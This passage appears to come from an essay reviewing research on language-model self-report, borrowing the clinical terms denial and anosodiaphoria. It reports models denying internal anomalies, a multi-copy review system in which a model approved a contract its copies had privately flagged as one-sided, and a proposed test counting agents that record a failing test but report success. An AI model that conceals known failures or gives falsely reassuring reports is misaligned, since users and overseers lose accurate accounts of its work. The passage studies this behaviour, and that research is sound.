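The results fit a model that could detect the injections equally well before and after the change, but that needed much more evidence to answer yes before it. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity from willingness to report, and measures sensitivity as *d′* = *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms), where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. After the change, *d′* is 0.35 − (−1.45), or about 1.8. Before it, the hit rate of 10.8 per cent corresponds to a *z* of −1.24. If sensitivity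 was also 1.8 then, the *z* for false alarms would be about −3.04, or roughly one false alarm in 850 trials, which researchers could easily record as zero.

This resembles a patient who knows about his paralysis but is reluctant to talk about it, except that here researchers found and removed part of the reluctance. "Trained reluctance" would describe it better than "denial". A model's statement that it has no anomaly may therefore reveal more about its training than about its condition. Lindsey notes that a model may also correctly describe itself as "a transformer-based language model" because it learned to do so in training, without examining itself.

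### Whether indifference is a better term

In *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, Fukui (2026) prefers Babinski's other term, anosodiaphoria (indifference to a known deficit), for models that register a defect and then report that all is well.

Fukui gave ten models four long documents, such as contracts and technical specifications, with contradictions planted between distant sections. When one copy of a model read a whole document, nine of the ten missed between 21 and 38 per cent of the contradictions. When five copies each read a part and the system combined their reviews into one report, the same nine missed between 74 and 100 per cent. This is unsurprising, since no copy had seen both halves of most contradictions.

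In one such run with Claude Opus 4.7, Fukui also asked the copies for private notes during the work. Two described how the contract favoured one side, and one wrote that it was "mutual on the surface and ran one direction underneath." The final report mentioned none of the four contradictions and approved the work. Fukui argues that the model perceived the problem but gave it no weight, and uses the term anosodiaphoria to describe this behaviour, not to diagnose or explain it.

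The comparison with anosodiaphoria has several weaknesses. Patients with the condition are indifferent to their own deficit, whereas the defect here was in a contract. The notes also do not show that any copy had recognised the planted errors, because noticing that a contract is one-sided differs from noticing that two of its clauses contradict each other. Finally, the notes were written answers to questions, not readings from a probe, so they are explicit statements that did not reach the report, perhaps because of how the system combined the copies' work.

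Fukui could not measure how often false reassurance happens. An automated judge was right in only 17 to 50 per cent of the cases it flagged, depending on its instructions, and a search for reassuring phrases mostly found ordinary agreement.

A better test would use the model's own work. A programming agent might run a test, see that its code fails, note the failure and then tell the user that the task is finished. Researchers could check the agent's notes and report against the test result, and count how often it recorded a failure but left it out of the report. A high count would not show indifference, because the agent might have lost track of the failure by the end of a long task, which would make it more like Schacter's golfer, or training might have rewarded it for reporting success. Until researchers can separate these causes, "unreported failure" describes the behaviour without guessing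 at a state of mind.
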